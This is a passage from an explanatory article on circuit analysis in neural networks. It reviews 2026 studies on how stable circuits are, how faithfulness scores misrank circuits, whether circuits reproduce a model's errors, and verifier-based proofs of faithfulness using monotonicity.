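Some of these circuits were not faithful. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the researchers searched with seven combinations of settings and found IOI circuits with only 3 to 12 edges, which disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. We can learn little from their differences about how much faithful circuits vary.

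The span of years gives better evidence. Six of the seven circuits gave outputs that differed from the model's on 19% or 20% of prompts, so they were about equally faithful, but one of them overlapped by only 8.6% with the most typical circuit. These two circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared only three. Given their sizes, their overlap could have been as high as 36%.

More prompts would reduce sampling error, but they would not help if several circuits fit the behaviour equally well, as in the six-component example. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that unstable results are consistent with such a tie but don't prove it.

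The overlap between circuits also depends on how researchers compute it. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compares circuits from a dense model and one with 75% of its weights set to zero. Both models predict the next step of short logical proofs, so the rules they need are known. The overlap was high for the ten top-scoring attention heads but low for groups of connections, where it was sometimes close to the overlap between random selections.

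Much of the agreement between heads came from ties. Each model has 1,024 heads. If they all had the same score and the software always took the ten lowest-numbered heads, two unrelated models would have an overlap of 100%. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap between the top ten heads fell sharply.

Other results held up better. After reinforcement learning on proofs that combine several rules, the models that improved most also had the largest share of components outside the single-rule circuits. Ablating these extra components in the sparse model reduced accuracy on combined proofs but had little effect on single-rule proofs. The ablation supports a claim about what particular components do, which an overlap score can't support.

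### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Even if a search finds several good circuits, a researcher needs a score that chooses well between them. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether scores do this by modifying published circuits. They replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of each circuit with the same number of components from outside it, so the alternatives were all the same size.

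They then gave each circuit two scores. The first, faithfulness, was the KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts. The second was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 100 other prompts, always with resampled activations outside the circuit. For the span of years, the second score was instead how often the circuit gave a valid year. They call it *misranking* when the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on the second score. The table gives the share of misranked pairs for each baseline used to measure faithfulness.

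| Task | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Span of years | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

Zero ablation was no better than chance on the span-of-years task, since choosing at random would misrank at most half of the pairs. In the pairs misranked there, the favoured circuit's rate of valid years was 25.5 percentage points lower than the other circuit's. Among circuits found by automatic search, faithfulness measured with resampling misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

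The mean and zero columns compare a circuit's behaviour under one ablation with its behaviour under another, because the second score always uses resampling. Neither score shows how the circuit works inside the intact model. The resampling column is a fairer test, and there the misranked circuits did worse by only 1.2 to 4.0 points on average.

Even a misranking under resampling may not be a mistake. Suppose the model gives two names probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 changes the answer, but its KL divergence from the model is only 0.0008. A circuit that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 preserves the answer, but its divergence is 1.57 because its probabilities are much further from the model's.

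Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a circuit's altered surroundings. Its components still compute normally, but from partly replaced inputs, so a circuit can score well because it is robust to the replacements. To test this, they selected 100 persistent misrankings. Restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed 96 of them. This is good evidence that altered surroundings can cause misranking, but it doesn't show how often they do, because the researchers selected the cases.

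### The model's mistakes

If a circuit is the mechanism behind the model's answers, it should reproduce the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model, separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. These are their results for IOI in GPT-2 small with mean ablation.

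| Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge pruning, about 260 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of GPT-2's errors. All four circuits reproduce fewer because they usually give the right answer where GPT-2 gets it wrong. An average score barely reflects this because errors are rare. In one set of 26,000 prompts, GPT-2 made 225 errors, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with it 99.1% of the time.

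Errors may be harder to reproduce partly because their margins are small, so a small disturbance can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers given by a similar margin. For science questions in Llama-3.1, this removed the gap for one circuit, which reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers, 54.9% of errors, and 46.7% of correct answers with similar margins. On IOI, gaps remained for every circuit in the table.

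When the search gave errors half of the total weight, ACDC's circuits still reproduced only 37.0% of them, up from 9.3%, and agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

Restoring omitted heads worked better. Zhang and colleagues added heads to the manual circuit at 63 combinations of head and token position. On the 26,000 prompts, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points. In one case, the added heads changed the queries of the S-inhibition and name mover heads, and the circuit gave the model's wrong answer, "Courtney", instead of "Sara". Adding these heads also worked better than adding random heads or shifting the scores towards the repeated name.

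The larger circuit reproduces about 137 more of the model's errors but about 106 fewer of its correct answers. Overall agreement therefore hardly changes, although the larger circuit explains far more of the model's failures. One can reasonably leave these heads out when explaining how GPT-2 usually solves IOI, but not when explaining why it fails. Zhang and colleagues consider reproducing errors a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation.

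### Proving faithfulness over a range

All the tests so far use a finite sample of prompts and replacement values. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that an image classifier's circuit stays close to the full model over a continuous range, where each pixel can change by any small amount.

To prove faithfulness over a range of inputs, they join the full network and the circuit into one larger network that receives a single image. A *verifier*, a program that proves limits on what a network can output, then checks whether the two outputs can differ by more than a tolerance δ. To cover a range of replacement values, they give the two halves separate inputs. The circuit processes a fixed image, while the components outside it are set to the activations the full network produces on any image in the range.

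They compared this with a search that tested only samples. The table shows how often the sampled circuits stayed within the tolerance over the whole input range, as the proven circuits always did.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that passed | Average size, sampled and proven | Average time, sampled and proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.23 s and 2,971 s |
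| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.31 s and 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.11 s and 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 s and 180 s |

The proven circuits needed only a few more components but thousands of times as much computation.

Hadad and colleagues also want circuits without unnecessary components, and here the way components combine matters again. Take a network with an input x between 0 and 1. Components v₁ and v₂ both output max(0, x), v₃ outputs x, and the network's output is

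v₁ − v₂ + v₃ = x

A search that zeroes components one at a time keeps them all, because removing any one changes the output. Yet the circuit containing only v₃ is perfectly faithful, since v₁ and v₂ cancel. Adding v₁ to this circuit makes it unfaithful, because the output becomes 2x, and adding v₂ as well makes it faithful again.

*Monotonicity* means that a faithful circuit stays faithful when components are added. Under this condition, a search that removes components one at a time ends with a circuit from which no component or group can be removed without losing faithfulness. If the result contained a smaller faithful circuit, every larger circuit containing that one would also be faithful, so the search would have removed the extra components when it tested them.

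Monotonicity is different from additivity. In this network, removing v₁ lowers the output by x, removing v₂ raises it by x, and removing both leaves it unchanged, so the effects add exactly. Monotonicity still fails because the effects have opposite signs. In an OR gate with both inputs on, the effects don't add, but monotonicity holds because adding an input to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Monotonicity doesn't make the circuit unique, though, since the search keeps only the input it tests last, as ACDC does.

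Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds if a circuit has to be faithful over a range of inputs and over replacement values from at least the same range. They also assume that any mixture of activations from two inputs in the range is a state the network could reach on a single input. This assumption is a strict form of compatible values.

The cancelling pair shows why the condition is needed. In real runs, v₁ and v₂ are always equal, so a circuit containing only v₃ passes whichever input the replacement values for v₁ and v₂ come from. If we add v₁ to the circuit, run it on x = 1, and take v₂ from a run on x = 0.5, the output is 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 instead of 1. This larger circuit fails because no input produces v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0.5 together. If one did, the circuit containing only v₃ would also fail when the replacement values came from that input.

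Grant and colleagues' result about boxes suggests that components that compute from the same input will rarely meet this condition exactly. The guarantee that nothing unnecessary remains depends on the condition, though the proofs of faithfulness don't.

Hadad and colleagues also use monotonicity to put a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. They look for groups of up to three components that break faithfulness when removed together from the full network. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each group. For example, if removing A and B together breaks faithfulness, and so does removing C alone, a faithful circuit needs C and at least one of A and B, so it has at least two components. In some runs, the one-at-a-time search found a circuit of exactly the minimum size, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit existed.

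So far, the method works only for fairly small networks. Hadad and colleagues used standard image models from the verification literature, and their circuits had about 5 to 66 neurons or image filters. Proving faithfulness over a range of replacement values took about 90 minutes per circuit on CIFAR-10. Current verifiers can handle image networks with around a million parameters, but transformers remain a major challenge. GPT-2 small, for example, has about 124 million parameters.
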